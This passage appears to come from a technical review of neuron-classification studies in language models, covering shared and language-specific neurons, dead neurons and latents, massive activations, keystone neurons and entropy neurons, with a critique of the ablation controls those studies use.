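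In contrast, the specific and partially shared neurons seemed to matter little. The June version gives English accuracies of 53.7% without the specific neurons and 52.9% without the partially shared ones. But the classes differ in how many of their neurons are active on the input. All the all-shared neurons are active on the English version, by definition. A specific neuron is active in only one of nine languages, so on average a ninth of the specific neurons, or about 0.35% of all neurons, are active on any one version. Setting the others to zero removes only small negative values. Ablating the specific neurons is therefore a very mild change, and it can't show that a neuron specific to English is unimportant for English.

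A fairer comparison would ablate the same number of neurons from each class, using only neurons active on the input. For English, each ablation would remove up to 0.35% of neurons, if English has an average number of specific neurons.

### Matching the size of the activations

A control should match the ablated neurons in the size of their activations as well as their number. Wang and colleagues measured each neuron's share of its layer's total contribution:

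Cᵢ = |aᵢ|·‖vᵢ‖ / (|a₁|·‖v₁‖ + |a₂|·‖v₂‖ + …)

The numerator is the neuron's contribution length. The June version reports that in the upper layers on XNLI, all-shared neurons made up under 10% of neurons and non-activated ones about 80%, but the two groups had about the same total contribution. The average all-shared neuron therefore contributed at least eight times as much as the average non-activated one.

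All-shared neurons have high contribution scores partly because of how the census sorts neurons. On any input, their activations are positive and have no upper limit, while those of non-activated GELU neurons lie between −0.17 and zero.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the control. Suppose a layer's all-shared neurons are 10% of the total and supply 45% of the contribution length, the non-activated neurons are 80% and also supply 45%, and the remaining 10% of neurons supply the rest. Removing the all-shared neurons takes away 45% of the contribution length, while removing the same number of neurons chosen at random takes away about 10%. A random set would need to include about 45% of the layer's neurons to match the all-shared ablation.

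The existing controls suggest that total size isn't the whole explanation. Removing a random 75% of neurons takes away about 75% of the contribution length on average, yet BLOOMZ still scored 36.0% in English, compared with 16.7% without the all-shared neurons. Similarly, Llama 2's English accuracy fell from 59.1% to 3.0% without the all-shared neurons, but only to 46.1% without a random 25% of neurons and 28.7% without a random 55%.

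Random removal is mild in another way, though, because it takes a similar proportion of every kind of neuron. The block's output becomes smaller and noisier but keeps roughly the same direction, whereas removing a whole class can change the direction. This may be why, in eight of the nine languages, removing the 55.35% of Llama 2's neurons that were non-activated did more harm than removing a random 55%. Accuracy in those eight languages was 5.0% to 14.2% without the non-activated neurons and 19.0% to 30.3% without the random ones, even though the random sets included about half of the all-shared neurons.

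A stricter control could work as follows:

1. Calculate the contribution length of every neuron on the input, at the positions where the ablation applies.
2. Pair each all-shared neuron with a neuron of another class in the same layer that has a similar contribution length.
3. Leave out the all-shared neurons that have no partner. There will be many, because at least half of the neurons active on an XNLI input in BLOOMZ are all-shared.
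4. Ablate the paired all-shared neurons in one run and their partners in another, then compare the damage.
5. Report the length of the summed vector that each ablation removes, as well as the number of neurons and their total contribution length.

The summed vector matters because contributions in different directions partly cancel. If the all-shared neurons still did more damage after this matching, we would have good reason to think their role is special and not just large.

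In the June version, Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite of ablation. They raised the inactive values of neurons that were active in only some languages to just above zero, which turned them into all-shared neurons. Doing this to both the specific and the partially shared neurons raised accuracy in eight of nine languages, and average accuracy across all nine rose by 0.5 percentage points. They conclude that more all-shared neurons can improve accuracy.

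The evidence for this is weak. Converting the partially shared neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points in Russian and 1.9 in Turkish, but setting the same neurons to zero also raised it, by 1.6 and 1.2 points. If the gains came from more sharing, removing these neurons should not have helped too. The conversion also changes the class shares completely while barely changing the model, because it only moves each activation from a small negative number to a small positive one.

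### Shared and exclusive neurons in newer models

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, counted shared neurons in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used 1,000 sentences each in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They define a neuron as active on a sentence if setting its parameters to zero moves the model's output vector by at least a distance σ. This definition avoids the problem of small activations because it measures the effect of removing the neuron. A neuron belongs to a language if it is active on every sentence in that language.

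A "neuron" here is any row or column of the model's parameter matrices, so the count extends beyond MLP neurons. Shared neurons belong to all six languages. Exclusive neurons belong to a given language but not to all six, so a neuron that belongs to both French and German still counts as exclusive. The paper's main measure is

shared neuron ratio = number of shared neurons / average number of exclusive neurons per language

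Each group made up roughly 0.3% of all neurons. This is consistent with the 9.85% in BLOOMZ, because a neuron can have an activation above zero in every language even if removing it has no noticeable effect.

Within model series such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose with each generation, as did scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics. The average correlation between the ratio and the scores was 0.92. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that models are developing a form of abstract thought that doesn't depend on any language.

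A correlation of 0.92 is less impressive when a series has only three models, because two unrelated quantities would reach it about 13% of the time. The same pattern in several series is stronger evidence. A more serious problem is that newer models tend to be better at most things, so anything else that changes steadily between generations would also correlate with multilingual ability.

Requiring a neuron to be active on every sentence also affects the ratio, because the rule gets stricter as groups grow. A neuron that is active on 99.9% of sentences in every language has a 37% chance of being active on all 1,000 in one language, but only a 0.25% chance of doing so in all six. About 93% of such neurons would count as exclusive to at least one language, although they are equally likely to be active in every language. If the activation rate rose to 99.99%, 55% would be shared and 45% exclusive.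 A small increase in the activation rate could therefore produce a large increase in the ratio, without any change in how the model divides its neurons between languages. Requiring activity on only a minimum share of sentences, such as 95%, would avoid most of this problem.

Chen and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing either the shared or the exclusive neurons greatly increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, while removing the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. This control matches the number of neurons removed but not the size of their effect on the output. Because the method selects neurons whose removal changes the output, removing them should do more damage than removing random ones.

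Comparing the shared neurons with the exclusive ones is more informative, since both groups had to pass the same test. Chen and colleagues divide the rise in perplexity by the number of neurons in each group and find that the shared neurons' relative importance tends to grow in later generations. The shared neurons may still exceed σ by a wider margin, so this comparison also needs to match neurons by that margin. Perplexity also exaggerates large effects because it is the exponential of the average loss. An ablation that raises the loss from 2 to 6 has twice the effect on loss as one that raises it from 2 to 4, but more than eight times the effect on perplexity.

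The clearest difference from the BLOOMZ results is that removing exclusive neurons damaged the model, while removing specific neurons from BLOOMZ changed almost nothing. The two ablations test different things. Chen and colleagues removed neurons that affect every sentence in a language and then tested the model on that language, whereas most of the specific neurons removed from BLOOMZ were inactive on the input.

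## Units that never fire and units with a specific trigger

The non-activated class is often the largest in a census, as it was in BLOOMZ. Its units can be inactive for four different reasons, and each reason has its own test.

| Reason for silence | Test | Result if the reason is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold hides the activity | Lower the threshold and check negative activations | The unit is active on the existing prompts |
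| The prompt set lacks the right domain | Add prompts from new domains | The unit fires on one of them |
| The trigger is too rare | Keep doubling the amount of text | The number of silent units keeps falling |
| The unit can't fire | Calculate its highest possible input from its weights | The highest input is below zero |

The domain test needs a control. If 1,000 medical prompts activate 200 previously silent units, some of those units may have fired only because the model processed more text. Running 1,000 extra prompts of the original kinds instead shows how many silent units fire from added text alone.

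The change in the number of silent units as prompts are added is better evidence of rare triggers than any single count. Suppose 5,000 units are silent after 1,000 prompts, 4,000 after 2,000 and 3,200 after 4,000. Each doubling of the prompts activates a fifth of the silent units, so many of the remaining ones probably have rare triggers. If the counts were 5,000, 4,950 and 4,940, more text of the same kind would be unlikely to activate many more units.

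For a plain ReLU neuron, one can sometimes prove that it can't fire. In most current models, a normalisation step gives the state a fixed length of √d before it enters the MLP block, where d is the number of dimensions (this assumes that the step's learned scale and constant are folded into the neuron's weights). The highest possible input to the nonlinear function is then

‖wᵢ‖·√d + cᵢ

With 4,096 dimensions and input weights of length 0.5, a neuron's pre-activation is at most 32 + cᵢ, so a neuron with a constant below −32 can never fire. A neuron with a constant of −10 might also never fire on real text, but the formula can't show this.

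Gated neurons usually have no bias terms. Without them, reversing the direction of the state reverses the sign of the gate input, so the gate input is positive for half of all possible directions. Such a neuron can always fire in principle unless its weights are zero. Calling it "dead" can only mean that its activations are extremely small or that real text never produces the states that would activate it.

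### Dead neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports a search for dead neurons in OPT, a family of older models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's ReLU neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so the search needed no threshold that could hide weak activity. The researchers used text from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, mathematics problems and code. To count dead neurons, they added more text from some of these sources, along with legal documents, medical abstracts, Stack Exchange and proceedings of the European Parliament, bringing the total to over 20 million tokens.

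In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons never fired. Almost all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and their live neurons also fired less often. Live neurons fired most rarely in the layers with the most dead neurons.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent simple features, such as individual words. These features are limited in number, so a large model can have neurons dedicated to many of them. Later layers represent finer distinctions in meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so few neurons are left unused.

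They acknowledge that some silent neurons may have triggers too rare to appear in their data. By the 3/N bound, a neuron that is silent on 20 million independent tokens could still fire on about one token in seven million. They argue that such neurons would also support their explanation, because a neuron with so rare a trigger is reserved for a specific feature. But if the explanation fits both neurons that never fire and neurons that rarely do, counting silent neurons can't test it. Counting them at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would at least show how many merely fire rarely.

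The 350M model had no dead neurons. Unlike the other models, it applies normalisation after the attention and MLP blocks instead of before them. Voita and colleagues think this explains the difference, although they didn't check by training two models that differ only in this respect. If they are right, moving the normalisation can eliminate dead neurons without changing the training text.

### Neurons that detect tokens

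Many of the live neurons in the first half of the network had triggers simple enough to list. Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors, neurons that fire on a few particular tokens whatever the earlier text. The procedure had three steps, on a smaller collection of over 5 million tokens:

1. For each neuron, find how many different tokens account for at least 95% of its activations, and keep the neuron if the answer is five or fewer.
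2. Of those tokens, keep the ones on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time they appear.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the remaining tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.

A neuron can pass the second-to-last step and fail the last. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times: 600 times on "school", 250 on "School", 130 on "schools" and 20 on other tokens. The first three tokens account for 98% of its activations, so it passes the second-to-last step. If it fires on nearly every "school" and "School" but only 60% of the time on "schools", the last step removes "schools". "school" and "School" account for only 85% of activations, so the neuron fails. It would pass if it fired on 96% of the appearances of "schools".

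Anyone who repeats this procedure should also require a minimum number of activations, because a neuron that fires once, on a token that appears once, meets both 95% criteria but could have almost any trigger.

The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million MLP neurons. This count excludes neurons that respond to longer phrases or to a word only in certain contexts. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier ones didn't. Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for sequences of two and three tokens.

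A token detector has a very specific trigger, but a census may put it in any class. One detector in layer 10 responds to "he", "him" and "himself". It would be active on most long prompts about people under the any-token rule and could easily count as broadly shared, but the last-token rule would class it as non-activated unless a prompt ended in one of these words. To find such neurons, a census has to record both which tokens and how many prompts activate each neuron.

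Voita and colleagues also examined what token detectors add to the residual stream. They compared each neuron's output vector with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. The neuron promotes the tokens that score highest in this comparison and suppresses those that score lowest. A detector for "school" promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", which could come next, and suppresses "school" itself.

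For over 80% of token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. A random vector would do this about half the time, so chance can't explain the result for thousands of neurons. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes information about the current word as it prepares to predict the next one. However, this evidence comes from the weights, and later layers may use an early neuron's output in ways that a comparison with the final vocabulary doesn't capture. Ablating the detectors and measuring how much information about the current word remains would be a more direct test.

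### Neurons that follow position

Some neurons in OPT fired only at certain positions, whatever the text. Voita and colleagues searched for them on sequences of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code. They calculated the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position, which measures how much knowing the position helps to predict whether the neuron fires:

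I = average over positions of [ rₜ log(rₜ/r) + (1 − rₜ) log((1 − rₜ)/(1 − r)) ]

Here rₜ is the neuron's activation rate at position t and r is its overall rate. If the rate is the same everywhere, every term is zero. If the neuron always fires at half of the positions and never at the rest, the result is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues selected neurons with a value above 0.05.

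This cut-off misses neurons that fire only at the very start. A neuron that always fires at the first ten positions and nowhere else has a value of about 0.03, even though position completely determines its activity. While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed neurons that fired only at the first few positions, which led them to study position.

In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons each fired in regularly spaced ranges of positions. The ranges were shifted from one neuron to the next, so together the ten neurons covered the whole sequence. Larger models had no such neurons, but they had others whose activity changed more gradually with position or stopped beyond a certain position.

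Unlike most current models, OPT adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. To see whether position neurons depend on this, Voita and colleagues trained a 125M model without any positional encoding. It still developed neurons that fired mainly before or after a certain position, but not neurons that fired at regularly spaced positions.

A census can misclassify position neurons when all the prompts have the same length. Suppose a neuron fires only at the first 100 positions, and every prompt has 128 tokens. The last-token rule classifies it as non-activated and the any-token rule classifies it as all-shared, though it responds to nothing in the text. Excluding the first 100 positions to avoid distortion from the opening tokens would also make it look dead. Placing the same passage at different distances from the start can show whether a neuron's activity follows the text or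 the position.

### Dead neurons in models trained with Muon

*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some neurons are silent because training failed to use them. The study examined Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model with a GELU gate. Essential AI trained it with Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) that has become popular for language models.

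Because gated neurons rarely output exact zeros, Dewulf and colleagues had to define "dead" differently. A neuron counts as dead if it meets two conditions:

- Its typical activation (the root mean square over many tokens) is below 5% of the median for its layer.
- Muon would give it almost no further training. Its leverage, a measure of its share of the update, is below 1% of the average in both sets of input weights.

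A dead neuron in this sense may still fire. Suppose a neuron's activation equals its layer's median value when it fires and is zero otherwise. Its root mean square falls below 5% of the median if it fires on fewer than 0.25% of tokens.

Early layers of Rnj-1 contained many dead neurons, while beyond layer ten they made up less than 0.1% of each layer. The four datasets gave almost identical totals:

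| Dataset | Dead neurons | Share also dead on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web text) | 5,633 | 99.8% |
| Nemotron-CC v2 (high-quality web text) | 5,628 | 99.9% |
| Nemotron-CC-Code (code) | 5,626 | 99.9% |
| UltraData-Math (mathematics) | 5,627 | 99.9% |

These are about 1.1% of the model's 524,288 MLP neurons. Dewulf and colleagues report in the text that 99.7% of the dead neurons are dead on every dataset, but their table's caption gives 99.8%. Both figures can be correct if they have different denominators. The table's percentages imply that between 5,620 and 5,623 neurons are dead on all four datasets, which is 99.8% of the neurons dead on FineWeb-Edu. It is also 99.7% of the neurons dead on at least one dataset if there are about 5,640 of those, which is consistent with the table.

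Dewulf and colleagues infer that these neurons contribute little to the model in general, rather than responding only to a kind of data that some of the datasets lack. The overlap between datasets rules out neurons reserved for code or mathematics. But they don't include a separate test of other languages, and a neuron reserved for Thai would have small activations and receive little training on all four datasets. Running the same test on multilingual text would settle this.

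Their explanation for the dead neurons starts with how Muon updates the weights. Muon collects recent gradients, which indicate how to change the weights, into a matrix with one row per neuron, then adjusts the matrix so that no direction dominates the update. A neuron's leverage is the squared length of its adjusted row. In a layer with 4,096 input dimensions and 16,384 neurons, the leverages always add up to 4,096, so the average is 0.25, but they can be uneven. In the extreme case, 4,096 neurons could have a leverage of 1 and the other 12,288 a leverage of 0.

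A neuron with small gradients tends to get a short row in Muon's update, so it learns slowly and contributes little to the output, which keeps its gradients small. A square matrix doesn't have this problem because Muon gives every row of its update a length of 1.

The models that Dewulf and colleagues trained themselves provide good evidence for this explanation. When they trained a 340-million-parameter model with Muon, its neurons split into two clusters, one with near-average leverage and one with almost none. When they rescaled the rows of each update to equal lengths, the second cluster disappeared and the model's prediction loss fell. The benefit was less clear at 1.1 billion parameters, where the rescaled version averaged 55.5% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 56.0% for Muon.

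The evidence from Rnj-1 is weaker because nobody has trained the same model with another optimizer. Dewulf and colleagues call their tests of published models preliminary. They also examined Laguna-XS.2, where about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead. Its later layers divide the MLP into many small blocks, whose matrices have fewer rows than columns. Muon gives the rows of such matrices equal lengths, and these layers had no dead neurons, as the theory predicts. But dead neurons were also concentrated in the early layers of Rnj-1, so depth could explain part of the difference.

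Muon can't be the only cause of dead neurons, since OPT has them too and is older than Muon. The two studies define dead neurons differently, so we can't conclude from the 1.1% in Rnj-1 and the 70% in some OPT layers that newer models have fewer dead neurons.

### Dead latents and the observation window

SAE latents can die during training. In an SAE with a plain ReLU, a latent with a negative input outputs zero and gets no training signal from that token. If its input becomes negative on all tokens, the latent may never recover.

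Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resetting dead latents during training. At four points, they looked for latents that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors, and pointed them towards inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. The share of dead latents in a finished SAE therefore depends partly on whether its developers used a method like this.

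Other latents in their SAEs were nearly dead. In one SAE, the activation rates formed two clusters, around one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more active cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the ultralow-density cluster were. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the ultralow-density cluster was probably a product of SAE training and not a property of the language model. Longer training killed more of these latents.

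Whether a census counts such latents as dead depends on how much text it covers. The table gives the chance that a latent never fires in the observation window, assuming tokens are independent.

| Activation rate | 4,096 tokens | 1 million | 41 million | 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 0.005% | about 0% | about 0% |
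| 1 in 10 million | 99.96% | 90% | 1.7% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100% | 99% | 66% | 36% |

With 4,096 tokens, almost all the latents in both clusters look dead, including the interpretable ones. A million tokens separates the clusters well. With 102 million, nearly every latent in the ultralow-density cluster has fired, although few of them are interpretable. A longer window is better for finding latents that never fire, but a low dead count doesn't mean the other latents are useful. Publishing a histogram of activation rates avoids relying on a single cut-off.

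Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in 10,000 training steps, or about 41 million tokens for their SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. They also recorded which latents were silent in each batch, but considered this measure noisy because it often marks rarely firing latents as dead. They don't report dead counts for several window lengths, so how much the window length affects the count in their SAEs is unknown. Because the SAE changes during the window, a latent that fires early and then dies still counts as alive.

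Researchers compared a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latent activations, with their own design, which adjusts the penalty on each latent based on its past activity. They didn't reset dead latents or use any other common method to revive them.

| Model and average number of active latents | Dead in TopK | Dead in the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 70M, about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
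| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

In a census, at least 80% of the last TopK SAE's latents would be non-activated, compared with about half as many for the new design, although both SAEs describe the same layer of Llama. The size of the non-activated class here depends far more on the SAE than on the language model. The new design was also less accurate, despite having fewer dead latents. With about 128 active latents, it accounted for 47% of the variance in Llama's activations, while TopK accounted for 66%.

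Latents can die even when there is plenty for them to respond to. Chaudhry and colleagues built artificial data from 1,024 directions, choosing 16 at random for each data point, so every direction appeared in about 1.6% of the data. When the directions overlapped strongly, 97.7% of the latents in a TopK SAE died. Rare triggers can't explain this, and they attribute it to the overlap, because similar latents compete and the same few are selected repeatedly.

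Their explanation of why the new design helps is less convincing. Their formula lowers the penalty for latents that have been more active, but their discussion describes the opposite. They also suggest that some of the remaining silent latents in the Llama SAE have rare triggers that didn't appear often enough in about 400 million training tokens.

### Finding a silent neuron's trigger from its weights

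Researchers can sometimes work out what a silent neuron would respond to without finding any text that activates it. Gibson (2025) did this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*.

The input to a first-layer neuron comes from the current token and from attention. A token's attention weight is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. This sum depends on the whole text, so it normally has to be recalculated for each text. Gibson found that, for six of the layer's attention heads (separate parts of the attention block), the sum varies fairly little from text to text. These heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. Gibson therefore measured the sums on a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants.

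With the sums fixed, the six heads' contribution to neuron j is approximately a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens:

contribution to neuron j ≈ p₁·sⱼ(x₁) + p₂·sⱼ(x₂) + …

The weight pᵢ depends on the position of token xᵢ, and the score sⱼ(xᵢ) measures how much that token raises or lowers the neuron's input. One can calculate the score of every token in the vocabulary from the model's weights, and the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens suggest what kind of text would activate the neuron.

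For neuron 704, the highest-scoring tokens include "British", "favour", "colour" and "behaviour", and the lowest-scoring include "favor", "color" and "Texas". The neuron responds to Commonwealth English rather than American English. It didn't activate on the calibration text, which lacked the right domain, so a census of that text alone would have classed it as non-activated. The weights could be used to identify which domain to add. Gibson found over 100 neurons that were sensitive to the surrounding text, including ones for astronomy, religion and code.

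Gibson checked the approximation on 1,000 web texts. For the median neuron, the correlation between the predicted and true contributions was 0.95, and the prediction left about 14% of the variance unexplained. The approximation is less accurate on texts with an unusual proportion of very common words. For example, it underestimated the contribution to the religion neuron on a passage from the Bible. A calibration text from the same domain should improve the result.

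A neuron may not fire despite a high score, because the current token and the other attention heads also affect its input. Gibson calculated the scores with "the" as the current token, in the middle of the longest text the model can process. Confirming a suspected trigger requires running the model on a text with many high-scoring tokens and comparing the neuron's activation with that on a similar text without them.

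The method is hard to apply to most current language models. They encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention block, so, as Gibson points out, a head's preference for one token over another may change with position. In deeper layers, the input also depends on what the earlier layers have computed, so a list of tokens may not describe the trigger. Searching for text that activates the unit, as the methods in *ContextBench* do, is more practical there. A successful search shows that the unit can fire, but a failed one may only mean that the trigger is hard to find.

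## Units active on most prompts

A unit active on most or all prompts may be doing one of several different things. The table gives a test for each.

| What the unit may be | Test | Result if correct |
|---|---|---|
| A constant offset | Set the unit to zero, then to its average at each position | Zero does damage and the average does almost none |
| A response to something in every prompt | Vary the chat template or punctuation; for the first token, ablate the unit there only | The activity disappears with the shared item, or ablation at the first token does most of the damage |
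| A control on confidence or word frequency | Mean-ablate the unit, then repeat with the suspected route to the output held fixed | Confidence changes, the top prediction rarely does, and the effect shrinks in the repeat |
| A graded variable | Compare activation size with the variable on new text, then swap the unit's active values between tokens | The two rise and fall together, and swapping does damage |
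| A mixture of narrow features | Read texts from the whole range of activations, then remove one kind of text at a time | The texts fall into unrelated kinds, and the activation rate drops in steps |

The first test needs a separate average for each position. Suppose a unit has an activation of 400 on the first token and 2 on every other token. In prompts of 100 tokens, its overall average is about 6. Fixing the activation at 6 everywhere removes nearly all of the first-token signal, so the model may break even though the unit's activation at each position is the same in every prompt.

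The swapping test is for units whose activation size matters more than whether they are active. For example, a unit whose activation rises from 1 at the start of each sentence to 9 at the end is all-shared at a threshold of 0.5, but the count misses all the information it passes to later layers.

A unit that responds to many unrelated features can be active on most prompts even if each feature is rare. If 20 features each occur independently in 5% of prompts, a unit that responds to any of them is active on 64% of prompts. With 60 such features, it is active on 95%.

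A unit can fit more than one row of the table. For example, a unit that responds to the first token with the same value every time is also a constant offset.

### Massive activations at the first token

The best-studied constant signals in language models are massive activations, which are coordinates of the residual stream, usually fewer than ten, with values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) summarises experiments in which setting massive activations to zero made the model much worse, while setting them to their average over different samples changed almost nothing.

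Massive activations occur mainly at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they substitute for bias terms in attention and don't form if the model has explicit parameters for this purpose. They are closely linked to attention sinks, where attention heads direct much of their attention to an uninformative early token.

MLP blocks help produce massive activations, although massive activations are not themselves MLP neurons. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, removing the first MLP block's contribution at the opening token alone prevented attention sinks from forming at any layer. Neurons that write this contribution would be strongly active at the start of every prompt, so an any-token census that includes the opening position would class them as all-shared.

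The model may need such a signal but not its exact value. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing attention sinks made performance worse, but moderately weakening them improved it. The number of these units could also differ between models because of how their attention works. In the experiments in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), adding a gate to the output of attention kept activations in the earlier layers relatively small.

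### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Ji, Chen and colleagues looked for neurons that are strongly active whatever the task. As in the 20-model study of shared neurons, they count each row or column of the attention and MLP matrices as a neuron. They selected "keystone neurons" in three steps:

1. Give the model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a coding task and a multilingual task. Average each neuron's absolute activation over the tokens of each answer.
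2. Within each matrix, keep the neurons that are among the most active on all four prompts.
3. Rank these neurons by activation and set a growing share of them to zero, from the top down, until the model's scores collapse.

The third step makes collapse part of the definition of keystone neurons, so the collapse after removing them is expected, but the small number of neurons it takes is informative. Llama 3.1 8B has 30 keystone neurons out of about 1.2 million. Across the 19 models, the count ranges from 22 in Llama 3.2 1B to 11,483 in a version of Qwen3-30B, and keystone neurons make up less than 0.2% of the total in all but one model.

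Repeating the selection with five different sets of prompts gave average overlaps (Jaccard indices) of 74% to 97%. But all five sets drew on the same four benchmarks and used similar instructions, and every multilingual prompt was in Chinese. The keystone neurons are therefore stable across questions of these types, but a novel or a French conversation might activate a different set of neurons.

With the keystone neurons set to zero, every model scored 0% on all four benchmarks. The damage to ordinary text prediction varied far more, as these results on web text show:

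| Model | Keystone neurons | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity without keystone neurons | Perplexity without as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90 | 11.8 | 522 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 12.4 | 18,824 | 13.8 |

Ji and colleagues also ran several controls:

- Removing the same number of random neurons usually did little harm, though it lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score from 94% to 64%. Drawing the random neurons from a single type of matrix also had limited effects in the two models tested.
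- Removing the neurons with the largest weights lowered the general-knowledge score from 71% to 68% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 76% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.
- In the same Llama model, it took about 144,000 random neurons to bring all four scores to zero, or 1,600 times the number of keystone neurons.
- Replacing each keystone neuron with a random one from the same matrix still caused a collapse.
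- So did fixing the keystone neurons at a constant, either their average over an answer or their value at the first generated token.

None of these controls matches the size of the activations, which was also a problem in the BLOOMZ ablations. The controls rule out large weights as the whole explanation, but ablating other neurons with equally large activations might do just as much damage.

### Lost abilities or a missing signal

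Ji and colleagues describe keystone neurons as a backbone that supports the model's capabilities. This could mean that the neurons implement general abilities, or only that the rest of the model can't work without a large, regular signal they supply.

The benchmark scores don't show that the abilities are gone. Guessing would score about 25% on the general-knowledge benchmark, which has four options per question, so a score of zero suggests broken output, as in the BLOOMZ ablations. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case, because it could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its average prediction loss rose by only about 0.22, compared with 0.09 for random neurons. When a model writes its own answer, each mistake becomes input for the next token, so moderate damage may grow until the answer is useless.

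*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result that is even harder to explain as a loss of abilities. Masking three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. A model that had lost all its abilities and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. A far higher perplexity means that the damaged model gives high probability to wrong tokens, as one would expect if later layers receive inputs unlike any in training.

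Keystone neurons also have high average activations that vary little, relative to those averages, between tokens and between the four prompts. Multiplying their outputs by a factor moderately above or below 1 made Qwen2.5 much worse, which Ji and colleagues take as evidence that the outputs are precisely calibrated. But any neurons with large outputs would be more sensitive to scaling than random ones, because a 10% change moves the state by 10 when the output has length 100 and by only 0.1 when it has length 1.

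The main evidence against a constant signal is that fixing the neurons at a constant also caused a collapse. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model needs the neurons' exact activations at each token. That conclusion depends on where they applied the constants. If they fixed the activations in the prompt as well as the answer, they would have overwritten any special value at the first token, as in the example of the unit with an activation of 400. If they fixed only the activations at generated tokens, the result is much better evidence that the variation matters.

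Three further ablations would help settle this: zeroing the neurons only at the first token, zeroing them everywhere else, and fixing them at a separate average for each position. If zeroing them at the first token did nearly all the damage and fixing them at their averages did almost none, the neurons would be supplying a regular signal.

Fine-tuning results give some support to the idea that keystone neurons do more than other neurons. Training only their weights on 10,000 mathematics problems raised Llama 3.2 1B Instruct's score on a set of school-level problems from 29% to 50%, while training the whole model raised it to 45%. But the experiment did not compare this with training the same number of random neurons, so the gain may come from changing very few weights rather than from choosing these neurons.

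For now, the collapse shows that these models can't run normally without their keystone neurons. It doesn't show that general abilities are located there.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons that look like constant offsets control how confident the model is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and other models. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

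Entropy neurons have large output vectors but almost no direct effect on which token the model prefers. Stolfo and colleagues found that they act through normalisation, which rescales the state to a standard size before the model scores the possible next tokens. The neurons write in directions that have little effect on the scores, so they make the state longer without changing the part that determines the scores. Normalisation then shrinks the whole state, including that part. Katz and Belinkov had earlier suggested that these neurons might instead add a constant bias.

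For example, suppose the useful part has length 10 and gives three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. This raises the total length to about 14.1, so normalisation shrinks the scores to 2.8, 1.4 and 0. The probabilities become 77%, 19% and 5%, so the tokens stay in the same order but the model is less confident.

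To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation twice, once normally and once with the scale of the normalisation step frozen. Freezing the scale removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small. About 80% of the effect passed through normalisation in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, compared with about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

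Mean ablation leaves a neuron's average contribution in place, so these effects come from variation in its activation. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small became more active when a passage repeated, which is when the model is most confident about the next token. Limiting the neuron's activation to its earlier average reduced prediction entropy by up to 70%. A census with a low threshold could count this neuron as active in both halves of the text and miss the change.

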